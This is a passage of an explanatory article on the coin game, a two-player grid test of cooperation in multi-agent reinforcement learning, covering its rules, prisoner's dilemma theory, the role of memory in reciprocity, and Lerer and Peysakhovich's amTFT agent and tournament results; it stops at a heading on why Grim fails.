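# The coin game as a test of cooperation in multi-agent reinforcement learning

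## The rules of the coin game and the ideas it rests on

The coin game is a two-player game on a small grid that tests whether self-interested players can learn to cooperate. Researchers use it in multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence in which several programs learn by trial and reward in a shared environment. One player is red and the other blue, and coins of both colours appear on the grid. A player earns 1 point for stepping on any coin, but if the coin has the partner's colour, the partner loses 2 points. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018; first version 2017) introduced the game. *VS-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for AI models that work with images as well as text, includes it with the same point values.

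### One short episode

This example uses a three-by-three board, with squares numbered 1 to 9 row by row from the top left. Red starts on 1 and Blue on 9. There is one coin on the board at a time, and both players move one square simultaneously on each step.

| Step | Coin | Red moves | Blue moves | Collector | Red's score | Blue's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red, on 2 | 1 to 2 | 9 to 8 | Red | 1 | 0 |
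| 2 | blue, on 5 | 2 to 1 | 8 to 5 | Blue | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | red, on 6 | 1 to 4 | 5 to 6 | Blue | −1 | 2 |
| 4 | blue, on 7 | 4 to 7 | 6 to 9 | Red | 0 | 0 |

The first two steps go well for both players. On step 2, Red is next to the blue coin but walks away from it. Then a red coin lands next to Blue while Red is two moves away, and Blue takes it. Blue gains 1 point for a single move and Red loses 2, so their combined score falls by 1. On step 4, a blue coin lands close to Red, and Red takes it. After four coins, both players are back at zero. If each had left the other's coins alone, the same four coins would have given them 2 points each, in exchange for a step or two of extra waiting.

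A coin is matching if it has the collector's colour and mismatched if it has the partner's. A player cooperates by taking only matching coins and defects by taking coins of either colour. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) notes that, in the short term, a player always gains by taking a coin within reach, whatever its colour. A common measure is the own-colour rate, the share of a player's collected coins that are matching. Both players in the episode have a rate of one half, about what a player who ignores colour would get. Two players who ignore colour average zero points, as Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) point out in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*.

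Each player sees the whole board and can move up, down, left or right. When a player collects a coin, a new one appears at a random place. In the version in *JaxMARL*, a software library of multi-agent test environments (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023), the board wraps around, so a player who walks off the right edge comes back on the left. In that version, if both players reach a coin at the same time, they both collect it. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's training, an episode, meaning one complete game, lasted 500 steps on average.

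Researchers have varied nearly all of these rules. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) draws the colour of each new coin at random. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) changes the points to 1 for a matching coin and 0.2 for a mismatched one. The episode above follows *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), which used a three-by-three board with one coin at all times and alternating colours. It gives the maximum score as a third of a point per step. This is easy to check for a board that wraps around, because every coin lies one or two moves away and every second coin is the player's own. A player with a fully cooperative partner therefore scores about once every three steps.

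### The prisoner's dilemma and tit-for-tat

The coin game is a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly, yet all are worse off if all do so. The simplest and most studied example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose, once and at the same time, between cooperating and defecting. Foerster and colleagues use these payoffs, with the row player's first in each pair:

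| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Player defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Whatever the partner does, a player gets 1 more by defecting, so both defect and get −2 each, when they could have had −1 each by cooperating. In this table, each defection adds 1 to the defector's payoff and takes 2 from the partner's, just as picking up a mismatched coin does.

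The exact payoffs can vary as long as they meet the conditions in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023). Let R be each player's payoff when both cooperate, P each player's payoff when both defect, T the payoff to a lone defector and S the payoff to a lone cooperator. A two-choice game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S, or both. The condition 2R > T + S rules out games in which the players would do better by taking turns exploiting each other. T > R is the motive of greed, because a player whose partner cooperates gets more by defecting, and P > S is the motive of fear, because a player whose partner defects also gets more by defecting. The prisoner's dilemma has both motives.

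In a single round, the players cannot escape the dilemma. If the same two players meet repeatedly, their strategies can depend on what has happened so far. This makes reciprocity possible, where a player cooperates with a partner who cooperates and withholds cooperation from one who does not. The classic example is tit-for-tat, a strategy made famous by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move.

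Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat, and a point in the next round counts γ times as much as a point now. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and can be read as the chance that there will be a next round. A player who defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round, when the partner retaliates. The total is 1 − 2γ, which is negative when γ exceeds one half. A player who defects for good gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round, for a total of 1 − γ/(1 − γ), which is also negative when γ exceeds one half. So if the players are likely enough to meet again, the best response to tit-for-tat, meaning the strategy that earns the most against it, is to cooperate throughout.

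Lerer and Peysakhovich list four reasons for tit-for-tat's popularity. Defectors cannot exploit it for long, while cooperators still benefit from it; two players who both use it get the cooperative payoff; it offers a way back to cooperation after an accidental defection; and it is simple enough for a partner to understand. Whether the third holds depends on the partner. A tit-for-tat player retaliates only once if the partner defects by accident and then goes on cooperating, but two strict tit-for-tat players will keep retaliating in turn after a single slip.

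The two founding papers have a small disagreement about whether two tit-for-tat players form a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other. Foerster and colleagues say they do, but Lerer and Peysakhovich disagree because they consider constant cooperation the best response to tit-for-tat. Without slips, tit-for-tat and constant cooperation produce the same moves and payoffs against a tit-for-tat player, so neither player gains by switching, and Foerster and colleagues seem right on the usual definition. Lerer and Peysakhovich's objection has some merit when players can slip.

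Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium in the repeated game, as it is in the single round. Unconditional cooperation does not solve this problem. Zhao and colleagues exclude it as a goal because a partner has no reason to cooperate with someone who will cooperate anyway.

### How the players learn

In all of this work the players start out knowing nothing and learn from reward. A policy is the rule by which a player chooses its moves. In the coin game it takes in the board and gives a probability to each of the four moves, and it is usually a neural network, a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, or weights. What the player tries to raise is its discounted return, the sum of its rewards r with later ones counting for less:

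r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Foerster and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.96, so a point 25 steps away is worth about 0.36 of a point now. They wanted a high value because cooperation needs a long horizon, since a player who gives almost no weight to the future has no reason to fear retaliation.

The standard way to improve a policy in these experiments is the policy gradient. The learner plays a batch of episodes (4,000 in Foerster and colleagues' setup), choosing moves at random according to its current probabilities. It then adjusts its weights slightly, so that moves become more likely if their return was better than expected and less likely if it was worse, and plays the next batch.

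With two players there is a complication, because each one's return depends on both policies. A naive learner improves its own reward while treating the partner as a fixed part of the environment. If θ₁ and θ₂ stand for the weights of the two players and V₁ for the first player's expected return, its update is

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)/∂θ₁

where δ is the size of the step. The partner's weights θ₂ enter this formula as a constant. In fact the partner is learning too, and what it learns depends on how the first player behaves, but nothing in the update takes account of that.

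The effect already appears in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of naive learners whose policies could depend on the previous round, so they could have learned tit-for-tat. Over 50 training runs they averaged −1.98 per round, almost exactly the payoff of mutual defection. Lerer and Peysakhovich ran a similar test but made it easier by starting every game as if both players had just cooperated. Cooperation emerged reliably only when they changed the payoffs so that cooperating was the better choice regardless of what the partner did, which meant the game was no longer a dilemma. They explain that many more starting points lead learners to constant defection than to a cooperative strategy. This makes sense because early in training the partner's moves hardly depend on the player's own, and against such a partner defection always gives the higher payoff.

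These failures ruled out an obvious approach, self-play, in which researchers train or test a method against a copy of itself. Self-play had produced very strong Go programs, but Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* why that success does not carry over. In a purely competitive game, a player who keeps learning best responses to a suitable mix of past opponents can reach an equilibrium strategy, which is the goal in such a game. In games with mixed motives, many of the equilibria are also the worst outcomes for everyone, and learning best responses leads to them.

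After step 3 of the episode above, the board showed Red on 4, Blue on 6 and a blue coin on 7, but it didn't show that Blue had just taken Red's coin. An ordinary network that receives only the present board therefore cannot reciprocate. A recurrent network carries a set of numbers from one step to the next and updates them at each step. This gives the player a history-dependent policy, which is one that can take past events into account. Foerster and colleagues used a recurrent network with 32 such numbers.

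### Why Lerer and Peysakhovich wanted a new game

After Axelrod asked how a person should behave in a social dilemma, Lerer and Peysakhovich asked how to build an artificial agent that behaves well in one. Their test was harder than the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because the agent could practise beforehand but then had to play a single game with an unknown partner. Older work on repeated games relied on the threat of defection in the next game to keep players cooperating. Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent had no next game, so it had to respond to its partner during the current one.

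The other difficulty was identifying cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, "cooperate" is a labelled action, and a player can see whether the partner chose it. In richer settings, Lerer and Peysakhovich write, cooperation and defection are "no longer simple labeled strategies" but sequences of choices. The coin game has four moves, none of which is labelled as cooperation. Tit-for-tat cannot be applied directly to these moves, because copying the partner's last move would mean going left because the partner went left.

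So a player has to learn what cooperative play looks like, learn to carry it out (which first means learning to reach coins), and then recognise it in another player. Cooperation is hard to recognise from a single move. On step 2, Red moved from square 2 to square 1 and left the blue coin to Blue. Red may have been showing restraint, but a player moving at random might have made the same move, and only a longer run of coins would tell the two apart. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* treats it as an attraction of the game that a player can be generous or selfish independently of whether it is efficient or clumsy.

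Cooperation also comes in degrees here. A player might take one mismatched coin in ten, or cooperate at first and less later. Du and colleagues list this among the ways real dilemmas differ from a two-by-two table, but they consider the most important difference to be that players must learn a whole policy to carry out their choice. They also describe how to apply the older definition to such games. Policies drawn from a cooperative set and a defecting set play each other many times, and the average returns are entered as R, P, T and S. If the inequalities hold, the game is a sequential social dilemma.

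Papers on the coin game often call it "high-dimensional", which can mislead newcomers. Foerster and colleagues present it as a higher-dimensional alternative to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a policy that remembers one round consists of only five probabilities: one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. A policy for the coin game needs an entry for every arrangement of players and coin. With a single coin, there are at most 9 × 9 × 9 × 2 = 1,458 arrangements on a three-by-three board and 31,250 on a five-by-five board. In this literature, "high-dimensional" means roughly that there are too many situations to list in a table, so a neural network has to generalise across them.

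A table could easily hold 31,250 rows. Lerer and Peysakhovich acknowledge that a simpler model would have worked for such a small game, but say they used neural networks because they wanted a method that would scale to larger games. Their network received the board as 100 zeros and ones, while their other test, a version of the video game Pong, used images of 42 by 42 pixels. The coin game also takes little computation to run. Rutherford and colleagues' version runs about 40 million steps per second with 10,000 boards in parallel and players moving at random.

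The table becomes too large to use once the player has to take the past into account. Two players with four moves each have 16 combinations of moves per step, so there are more than a trillion possible sequences over ten steps, even without counting where the coins appeared. A player that reciprocates has to compress this history into a usable summary.

Khan and colleagues study opponent shaping, which means choosing one's own behaviour or updates to steer what the partner learns. They use "high-dimensional" more broadly, to cover longer games and choices that take many moves to carry out as well as larger state spaces. The games they moved on to have about thirty times as many states as those researchers had previously used to test such methods.

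## Theory: what the rewards favour and why cooperation needs memory

### Where the zero comes from

Two players who ignore colour average zero points, however many coins they collect. Suppose each player collects c coins per step on average, and a share q of those coins is mismatched. A player gains c points per step from its own pickups and loses 2 points for each mismatched coin the partner takes, so it earns

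c − 2cq = c(1 − 2q)

points per step. If the two colours are equally common and neither player looks at them, q is one half and both earn nothing. If both take only matching coins, q is zero and both earn c.

Colour-blind players earn zero because the penalty is 2. With a penalty of p points they earn c(1 − p/2), which is half a point per coin when p is 1 and minus half a point per coin when p is 3. With no penalty there would be no dilemma, because both players would do best if whoever was nearer took each coin. Ties don't change the result, because if both players reach a coin together and both collect it, one pickup matches and the other doesn't, so half of the pickups are still mismatched.

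The zero reward is an average over the two players. If one colour-blind player collects c₁ coins per step and the other c₂, the first earns c₁ − c₂ per step and the second c₂ − c₁. The faster player therefore gains at the slower one's expense, and its score alone could be mistaken for evidence of cooperation.

Skill causes a similar problem even when the players are equally good. On a three-by-three board that wraps around, a player moving at random takes nine steps on average to reach a coin, while a player who heads straight for it takes 1.5. Yet two players who move at random average zero points, as do two who head straight for every coin. The table gives examples, with the points calculated from the formula.

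| Both players | Coins per player in 100 steps | Own-colour rate | Points per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move at random | 10 | 50% | 0 |
| Grab everything, expertly | 50 | 50% | 0 |
| Cooperate, clumsily | 6 | 100% | 6 |
| Collect well, mostly ignoring colour | 30 | 60% | 6 |
| Cooperate, expertly | 33 | 100% | 33 |

Readers cannot tell incompetence from defection by points alone, or by the own-colour rate when both produce a rate of 50%, so they also need the number of pickups. Khan and colleagues plot all three for the coin game, whereas Foerster and colleagues plot only the own-colour rate and the points. With two similar players, a reader can usually recover the number of pickups by dividing the points by 1 − 2q. This fails at an own-colour rate of one half, where the number of pickups matters most, because it means dividing zero by zero.

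The formula also shows that a pair can have a high own-colour rate and still lose much of its potential reward. A pair with a rate of 80% earns only 0.6c, which is 40% less than it would have earned by collecting the same number of coins cooperatively.

### The highest cooperative score

Zhao and colleagues give a maximum of a third of a point per step for their one-coin, three-by-three board. This is exact if the board wraps around and each new coin is equally likely to appear on any of the eight squares where its owner is not standing. Four of those squares are one move away, and the four diagonal ones are two moves away. The owner therefore needs 1.5 steps on average, and a red coin and a blue coin together take three. Waiting on a particular square doesn't help, because all squares on a wrap-around board have the same surroundings. Over the 50 steps that Zhao and colleagues simulated,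 the maximum is nearly 17 points per player.

The exact figure depends on where coins can appear. If a coin could also appear under its owner, the owner would have to step off and back on to collect it. The average would then rise to 14/9 steps, and the maximum would fall to about 0.32.

Other versions have different maximum scores. On a five-by-five wrap-around board with one coin, the average distance is 2.5 steps and the maximum is a fifth of a point per step. In Khan and colleagues' version, a new coin of the same colour replaces each collected coin, so neither player has to wait for the other. On a three-by-three board, this doubles the maximum to two thirds of a point per step. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's original game, a new coin appeared with probability 0.1 per step while the board was empty, so even perfect players spent most of their time waiting. Raw scores are therefore hard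 to compare across versions.

### Why unconditional cooperation fails

If both players cooperate, each can earn at most a third of a point per step, but a single player can earn more at the partner's expense. Suppose Blue always cooperates and Red goes for every coin on the one-coin board. For a rough estimate, suppose also that each player is equally likely to be one or two steps from a new coin, independently of the other. Red gets every red coin, in 1.5 steps on average. When the coin is blue, Red arrives first a quarter of the time and ties half of the time. Both players collect the coin in a tie, so Red collects three quarters of the blue coins, and a blue coin lasts 1.25 steps on average. Over one red coin and one blue coin, Red earns an average of 1.75 points in 2.75 steps, while Blue gains 0.75 from its own pickups and loses 1.5 to Red's.

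| Points per step | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 0.33 | −0.27 |
| **Player defects** | 0.64 | 0 |

These are estimates, but they meet all the conditions for a prisoner's dilemma by a wide margin. A player gets a higher reward by defecting, whether its partner cooperates or defects, and two cooperators get a higher total reward than a defector and a cooperator. The games between trained players described in the next section show the same order of payoffs.

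Unconditional cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium, since the best response to it is to grab. Lerer and Peysakhovich define a social dilemma as a game in which no cooperative pair of policies is an equilibrium. A pair is cooperative if it maximises the players' total reward from the current state. In their basic model, a policy depends only on the state of the game. They point out that other policies may still earn the cooperative payoffs by cooperating as long as all goes well and threatening to stop otherwise.

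### Why the present board is not enough

To carry out such a threat, a player has to know whether its partner has cooperated. After step 3 of the example episode, the board does not show that Blue has just taken Red's coin from square 6. If that coin had been on square 4 instead, Red would have collected it with the same move, Blue would have stepped onto an empty square 6, and the next blue coin could have appeared in the same place. The two boards would be identical, although Blue defected in only one of the two cases.

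A policy that sees only the board must give the same probabilities to Red's moves in both cases. Blue therefore gains a point by grabbing, and Red treats it no worse afterwards than it would have on that board anyway. In the version with alternating colours, a player has a further reason to grab, because taking a mismatched coin makes the next coin its own colour. Lerer and Peysakhovich conclude that players without memory cannot maintain cooperation in the coin game, because the current state contains no information about the partner's past behaviour. Khan and colleagues found positions that do reveal a recent grab, so this conclusion is slightly too strong. A later section discusses how far this weakens the game as a test.

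With memory, a player can use a strategy called grim trigger, which takes only matching coins until the partner takes a mismatched one, then grabs every coin for the rest of the game. On the one-coin board, a partner who grabs gains about 1 point at once but loses a third of a point on every later step, because two grabbers average zero. With a discount factor of γ, the discounted loss is γ/(1 − γ) × 1/3, which exceeds 1 when γ is above three quarters. Foerster et al. and Zhao et al. both used 0.96, which makes the loss 8 points. A patient enough player with a memory therefore does better by cooperating with a grim-trigger partner.

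*History Matters* (Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026), a paper about how AI agents delegate work to one another, isolates the effect of memory in a two-period game. In the first period, agent A can give up 0.1 points to give agent B 1 point. Then a coin flip decides whether B receives 10 points or none. In the second period, B chooses whether to give A 9 points, without losing any points itself.

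If B sees only the current state, it cannot make its gift depend on what A did, so A never gives up points to help B, and B gets 5 points on average. If B remembers the first period, it can withhold the 9 points unless A helped. A then helps, and A gets 8.9 points and B gets 6.

Lu and colleagues compare this with an equilibrium in which B has no memory and gives nothing, so A gets 0 and B gets 5. This comparison exaggerates how much A gains from memory, because their list of equilibria without memory includes one in which B always gives and A gets 9, slightly more than with memory. Memory adds the help in the first period, which raises the best total from 14 to 14.9. The example is also easier than the coin game in one respect, because B can reward or punish A without lowering its own payoff, whereas a coin-game player who leaves a mismatched coin alone gives up a point.

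### Memory within an episode and across episodes

Khan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of memory, which they call history and context. History covers the events of the current episode, and a player needs it for strategies such as tit-for-tat. Context also covers earlier episodes, during which the partner may have changed its policy by learning. Context matters over a lifetime, meaning a sequence of episodes in which at least one player keeps learning.

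A designer can give a player memory within an episode by using a recurrent network, which has to learn what to store, or by choosing a summary for the player to keep. Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent keeps only two numbers, a running total of what the partner has gained by departing from cooperative play and a count of the retaliation steps remaining. Such a summary is easier to understand, and the agent doesn't have to solve the hard problem of learning what to store, but the designer has to decide in advance what counts as a departure.

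Lu and colleagues use virtual money as another such summary. Two learners took turns in episodes of 20 steps, and the one whose turn it was could give up 1 point so that the other received 100. After 5,000 episodes they had learned never to help. Lu and colleagues then gave each agent one unit of money, which it could pay for the other's help, and let the agents see the balances. Both now helped on every turn, and each earned 990 points per episode. This result wasn't due to memory alone, because an agent that accepted payment was bound by contract to help.

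How firmly a player has to respond to what it remembers can be worked out for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. With Foerster and colleagues' payoffs, cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the partner 2. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability a if the player has just cooperated and with probability b if it has just defected. If the player's later moves stay the same, cooperating now costs it 1 and adds 2γ(a − b) to its return through the partner's next move. Cooperation pays if

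a − b > 1/(2γ),

so the partner's response has to be strong enough, but it doesn't have to be certain.

*Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe, 2024) derives the corresponding conditions for games of unlimited length without discounting. The conditions describe strategies that never defect first and against which an opponent can't earn more than it would from full cooperation. With a memory of one round, such a strategy always cooperates after the opponent cooperates, and cooperates with probability at most 1 − cost/benefit after the opponent defects. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, it can forgive up to half of all defections.

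If a strategy counts the partner's defections over the last n rounds, each defection must lower the strategy's probability of cooperating by at least cost/(n × benefit). With a memory of ten rounds and the same payoffs, a player who has seen three defections can cooperate with probability 0.85 at most. This is only a rough guide for the coin game, which has no fixed rounds and where a player may have no coin within reach when it wants to retaliate. It still suggests that a reciprocating player can tolerate an occasional mismatched coin, as long as its response grows with the number of mismatched coins its partner takes.

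A partner's weights can carry memory across episodes. Even if Blue sees only the board, a learning algorithm changes Blue's weights after each batch of episodes, so what Red does in one batch affects how Blue plays later. This is not enough to deter Red from grabbing if Blue is a naive learner, because Blue moves towards whatever earns it the most reward, and grabbing earns the most against any partner who doesn't respond. Opponent shaping exploits Red's influence on Blue's future play.

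Khan and colleagues tested the value of context with Shaper, their opponent-shaping method. Its recurrent network keeps its stored numbers from one episode to the next. In one test, the partner in a repeated prisoner's dilemma stopped learning after two episodes. Shaper averaged −0.8 per round, while a version that cleared its memory between episodes averaged −1.25.

A second test used matching pennies, in which one player wins if both choose the same side of a coin and the other wins if they differ. In two-round episodes, Shaper won 0.5 per round and the version without context won nothing. In 100-round episodes, both won 0.5 per round, presumably because a long episode reveals enough about the partner's current policy. The two kinds of memory can therefore partly replace each other, at least in games this simple.

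### Why mutual defection remains an equilibrium

Memory lets players reciprocate but does not force them to. If Blue grabs every coin regardless of what Red has done, Red's restraint has no effect on Blue, so Red's best response is to grab every coin too. The same holds for Blue, so two players who always defect are in equilibrium however much they can remember. Grim trigger depends on this equilibrium. Its threat to grab every coin is believable because neither player gains by stopping once both are grabbing.

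Which equilibrium the players reach then depends on how they learn. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that they did not cooperate reliably. Each player scored 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. A lone defector gained w, which the researchers varied, and a lone cooperator lost 1.5w. Each game ended with probability 0.05 after every round, so it lasted 20 rounds on average. The players remembered one round, which was enough to play tit-for-tat, grim trigger or win-stay, lose-shift. A player using win-stay, lose-shift cooperates whenever both players made the same choice in the last round.

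Impatience cannot explain why the learners still failed to cooperate. Against tit-for-tat, constant cooperation earns 20 points over an average game, while constant defection earns w once and then nothing. Lerer and Peysakhovich also note that people discover cooperation in experiments with similar settings.

By the inequality above, a player with a discount factor of 0.96 benefits from cooperating only when its partner is at least 52 percentage points more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. An untrained partner is far from meeting this condition because it hardly responds to the player's moves. As both players learn to defect, they also have less cooperation to respond to.

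Results from Zhao and colleagues fit this account. In their experiments with one-round memory, naive learners could find tit-for-tat if they started close enough to it, but never if they started close to random play. With payoffs equivalent to those used by Foerster and colleagues, naive learners learned to cooperate, on average over 20 runs, with probability 0.19 after mutual cooperation, 0.07 after a round in which only one player had cooperated, and almost never after mutual defection. They responded somewhat to the previous round, but far too little to make cooperation worthwhile.

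Cooperation is more likely to emerge in evolutionary models, as Lerer and Peysakhovich acknowledge. If a few tit-for-tat players appear in a large population of defectors, each loses one round to every defector it meets but gains many rounds of cooperation when it meets another tit-for-tat player. In Glynatsi and colleagues' simulations, where players copied successful strategies and new ones occasionally appeared at random, evolution strongly favoured strategies that could sustain cooperation. Longer memory raised the cooperation rate only when players attended to the order of their partner's moves rather than just counting them. Two naive learners in a coin game have no such population. Each adjusts its policy in small steps against a single partner, and a small step towards reciprocity brings no reward unless the partner takes it too.

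### The last step

Reciprocity also requires players to expect that the game may continue. Suppose both players know that an episode lasts exactly 50 steps. On step 50, taking a coin can't be punished later, so a player next to a coin takes it whatever its colour. On step 49, each player can foresee this and knows that restraint won't be returned, so it does the same. The same reasoning applies to every earlier step. This argument, called backward induction, leads to defection in every round of a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds, no matter how good the players' memories are.

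The argument that a known ending rules out cooperation works only if no player is indifferent between its options on the final step. In Lu and colleagues' two-period game, B doesn't care whether it gives A the 9 points, so it can base that choice on what happened earlier, and the players can cooperate even though they know when the game ends. A coin-game player next to a mismatched coin on the last step prefers to take it, because doing so earns a point.

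Players also have to know when the end is coming. A network that sees only the board cannot count steps, but a recurrent network can learn to. The memory that lets a player reciprocate may therefore also let it defect just before the end.

A random ending removes the problem. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained their agents in games where each step had a 0.002 probability of being the last, so a player who had already played 499 steps could still expect another 500. They tested the agents in games of fixed length to make payoffs easier to compare. The agents could not exploit the fixed length, because they had learned under random endings and did not count steps.

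Discounting has the same effect, because the discount factor works like the chance that the game continues. A factor of 0.96 corresponds to a 4% chance of ending on each step, or an average game of 25 steps.

Discounting alone is not enough to protect cooperation if training episodes stop at a fixed point and the learner ignores any reward after it. Zhao and colleagues simulated 50 steps with a discount factor of 0.96. In an endless game with steady rewards, about 13% of the discounted return would come after step 50. They therefore trained a second network to estimate the return still to come, and added its estimate for the final state to the rewards the players had collected. The learner then treats step 50 as a point in a continuing game. This protects cooperation only as far as the estimate reflects how the partner would respond after the cut-off, which the network has to infer from earlier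 steps.

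## Experiments with strategies designed to reciprocate

Ordinary learners settle into mutual defection even when they can remember enough to reciprocate. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore wrote the rule for reciprocating by hand in their 2017 agent, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT). The agent learns one policy for cooperating and another for defecting, and this fixed rule determines which one it uses at any moment.

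### How amTFT works

The agent gets its two policies from self-play with different rewards. Players that receive only their own points learn to grab every coin, while players that each receive the sum of both players' points learn to leave their partner's coins alone. Training on the sum removes the dilemma because it amounts to a single learner controlling both players.

In a test game, amTFT begins by cooperating, and while it cooperates it goes through these steps after each of the partner's moves:

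1. It compares the move with what its cooperative policy would have done in the partner's place. If they match, the partner's debit for that step is zero.
2. If they differ, it simulates two batches of games from that position, known as rollouts. One batch begins with the partner's actual move and the other with the cooperative move. After that, both players cooperate in both batches. The difference in the partner's average score is the debit, an estimate of what the partner gained by departing from cooperation.
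3. It adds the debit to a running total, and it keeps cooperating while the total is below a threshold.
4. Once the total crosses the threshold, it runs more simulations to find a number of steps, k, for which defection would cost the partner more than the total times a constant α, which is greater than 1. It defects for k steps, resets the total to zero and cooperates again.

Suppose Red in the example episode is an amTFT agent. On step 3, Blue takes the red coin on square 6, which a cooperator would have left for Red to collect on step 4. Blue gains 1 point, and because the colours alternate, its own next coin appears a step earlier, which is worth about a third of a point. If this debit of 1.33 is above the threshold, Red looks for a retaliation that reduces Blue's score by more than that. A blue coin has just appeared next to Red. If Red takes it, Blue loses 2 points instead of gaining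 1, so one step is probably enough. With no coin so close, Red would need at least five steps, since mutual defection lowers each player's score by a third of a point per step on average.

A high threshold helps the agent tolerate errors in its own estimates, but it also lets the partner cheat more without being punished. A high α increases the losses from cheating, but also those from false alarms.

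Unlike tit-for-tat, amTFT returns to cooperation after k steps of retaliation, whatever the partner does during those steps. A partner that always defects can therefore exploit amTFT each time it resumes cooperating. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest raising α after every retaliation to limit these losses.

The agent also has to see the partner's moves, know how the partner scores, and have a simulator of the game available while it plays. Lerer and Peysakhovich tried replacing the simulations with a network that predicts the debit. Cooperative players never take each other's coins, so their games contain no examples of what taking one is worth. They therefore had to train the network further on games in which one player mixed cooperative, selfish and random moves. The agent using this network maintained cooperation, though less efficiently than the agent using simulations.

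### When retaliation makes cooperation the best response

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove a theorem about an idealised amTFT with exact policies and no estimation errors. Let d* be the most a partner can gain, in any position, from a single departure from cooperation. The theorem assumes that in every position the partner's expected return from mutual cooperation exceeds its return from mutual defection by more than d*/γ, where γ is the discount factor. A partner who knows exactly how the agent works then earns the most by cooperating whenever amTFT cooperates and defecting whenever it defects. Two players who start out cooperating and make no mistakes will therefore cooperate forever.

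Retaliation begins one step after the departure, which is why d* is divided by γ. Since points far in the future count for little, the partner loses almost as much from a long but finite retaliation as from permanent defection, so for some retaliation length k the loss exceeds d*/γ. No single departure then benefits the partner, and by a standard result on sequential decisions, neither does a longer series of departures.

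The theorem has two further conditions. First, the defecting policies must be best responses to each other even when both players will return to cooperation after k steps. Otherwise, the partner might benefit from being punished. Second, the ways of cooperating must be interchangeable, so that players who separately learned to cooperate can still do so when paired, and divide the total reward in the same way. The coin game meets the second condition because players can get the highest total only by taking just the matching coins.

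In Lerer and Peysakhovich's version, the main condition holds by a modest margin. A cooperator collects a coin only about every 25 steps. With their discount factor of 0.98, all future cooperation is worth roughly 2 points, while taking the other player's coin gains about 1. Retaliation for a single coin must also last at least 25 steps, because the defector loses only about 0.04 points per step.

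### The tournament and its payoff matrix

Lerer and Peysakhovich trained 100 replicates on a five-by-five board, in episodes averaging 500 steps. They then had the strategies play each other in 1,000 fixed-length games per pairing. The strategies included pure cooperation, pure defection, amTFT and Grim, which defects for the rest of the game as soon as its partner makes a move that Grim's cooperative policy would not have made.

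They used three measures. Let S₁(X, Y) be the average score of a player using strategy X against a partner using strategy Y, and let S₂(X, Y) be the partner's average score. C is pure cooperation and D is pure defection.

- SelfMatch(X) = S₁(X, X) is what a player earns when both use the strategy.
- Safety(X) = S₁(X, D) − S₁(D, D) compares the strategy with defection when the partner defects. A large negative value means that defectors exploit it.
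- IncentC(X) = S₂(X, C) − S₂(X, D) is how much more the partner earns by cooperating than by defecting.

| Strategy | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Grim | 2 | 0 | −59 |

These figures are enough to reconstruct the payoffs of the underlying dilemma. Two cooperators earn 68 each and two defectors 2 each. A cooperator does 58 worse against a defector than a defector does, so it gets 2 − 58 = −56. A cooperator's partner loses 41 by cooperating instead of defecting, so a lone defector gets 68 + 41 = 109. The full tournament results agree:

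| Player's score against: | Cooperate | Defect | amTFT | Grim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 68 | −56 | 65 | −56 |
| **Defect** | 109 | 2 | 32 | 3 |
| **amTFT** | 69 | −14 | 63 | −14 |
| **Grim** | 109 | 2 | 33 | 2 |

The four scores in the top left corner form a prisoner's dilemma. A player scores 41 points more by defecting than by cooperating against a cooperator, and 58 more against a defector, so players have reason to defect out of both greed and fear. Two cooperators score 136 points in total, while a defector and a cooperator score 53.

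The scores also give a rough count of the coins. If two cooperators collect 68 each, a game contains about 68 coins of each colour. A defector who takes all of its own coins and 41 of its partner's scores 109. The partner collects 27 coins and loses 41, so it scores 27 − 82 = −55, almost exactly the measured figure. The defector's own-colour rate is then 62%, so a rate well above one half does not prove that an agent is leaving its partner's coins alone. If coins appeared as slowly as in training, the test games must have lasted well over 1,000 steps, so 68 is not a score for a 500-step episode.

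Against amTFT, a partner earns 65 by cooperating and 32 by defecting, so retaliation changes the partner's best choice. But a defector still earns far more from amTFT than from another defector, and amTFT loses 14 points against a defector, where defecting would have gained 2. Whether amTFT is a better choice than defection therefore depends on the partner. In a population of only these two strategies, amTFT earns more when more than about a third of the partners also use it. Against pure cooperators, defection earns 109 and amTFT only 69.

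Two amTFT players get 63 each, 5 less than two pure cooperators, while amTFT and a pure cooperator average 67. False alarms probably explain the difference. The rule doesn't let an amTFT player recognize when its partner is defecting as a punishment, so one mistaken retaliation can provoke another.

### Why Grim fails

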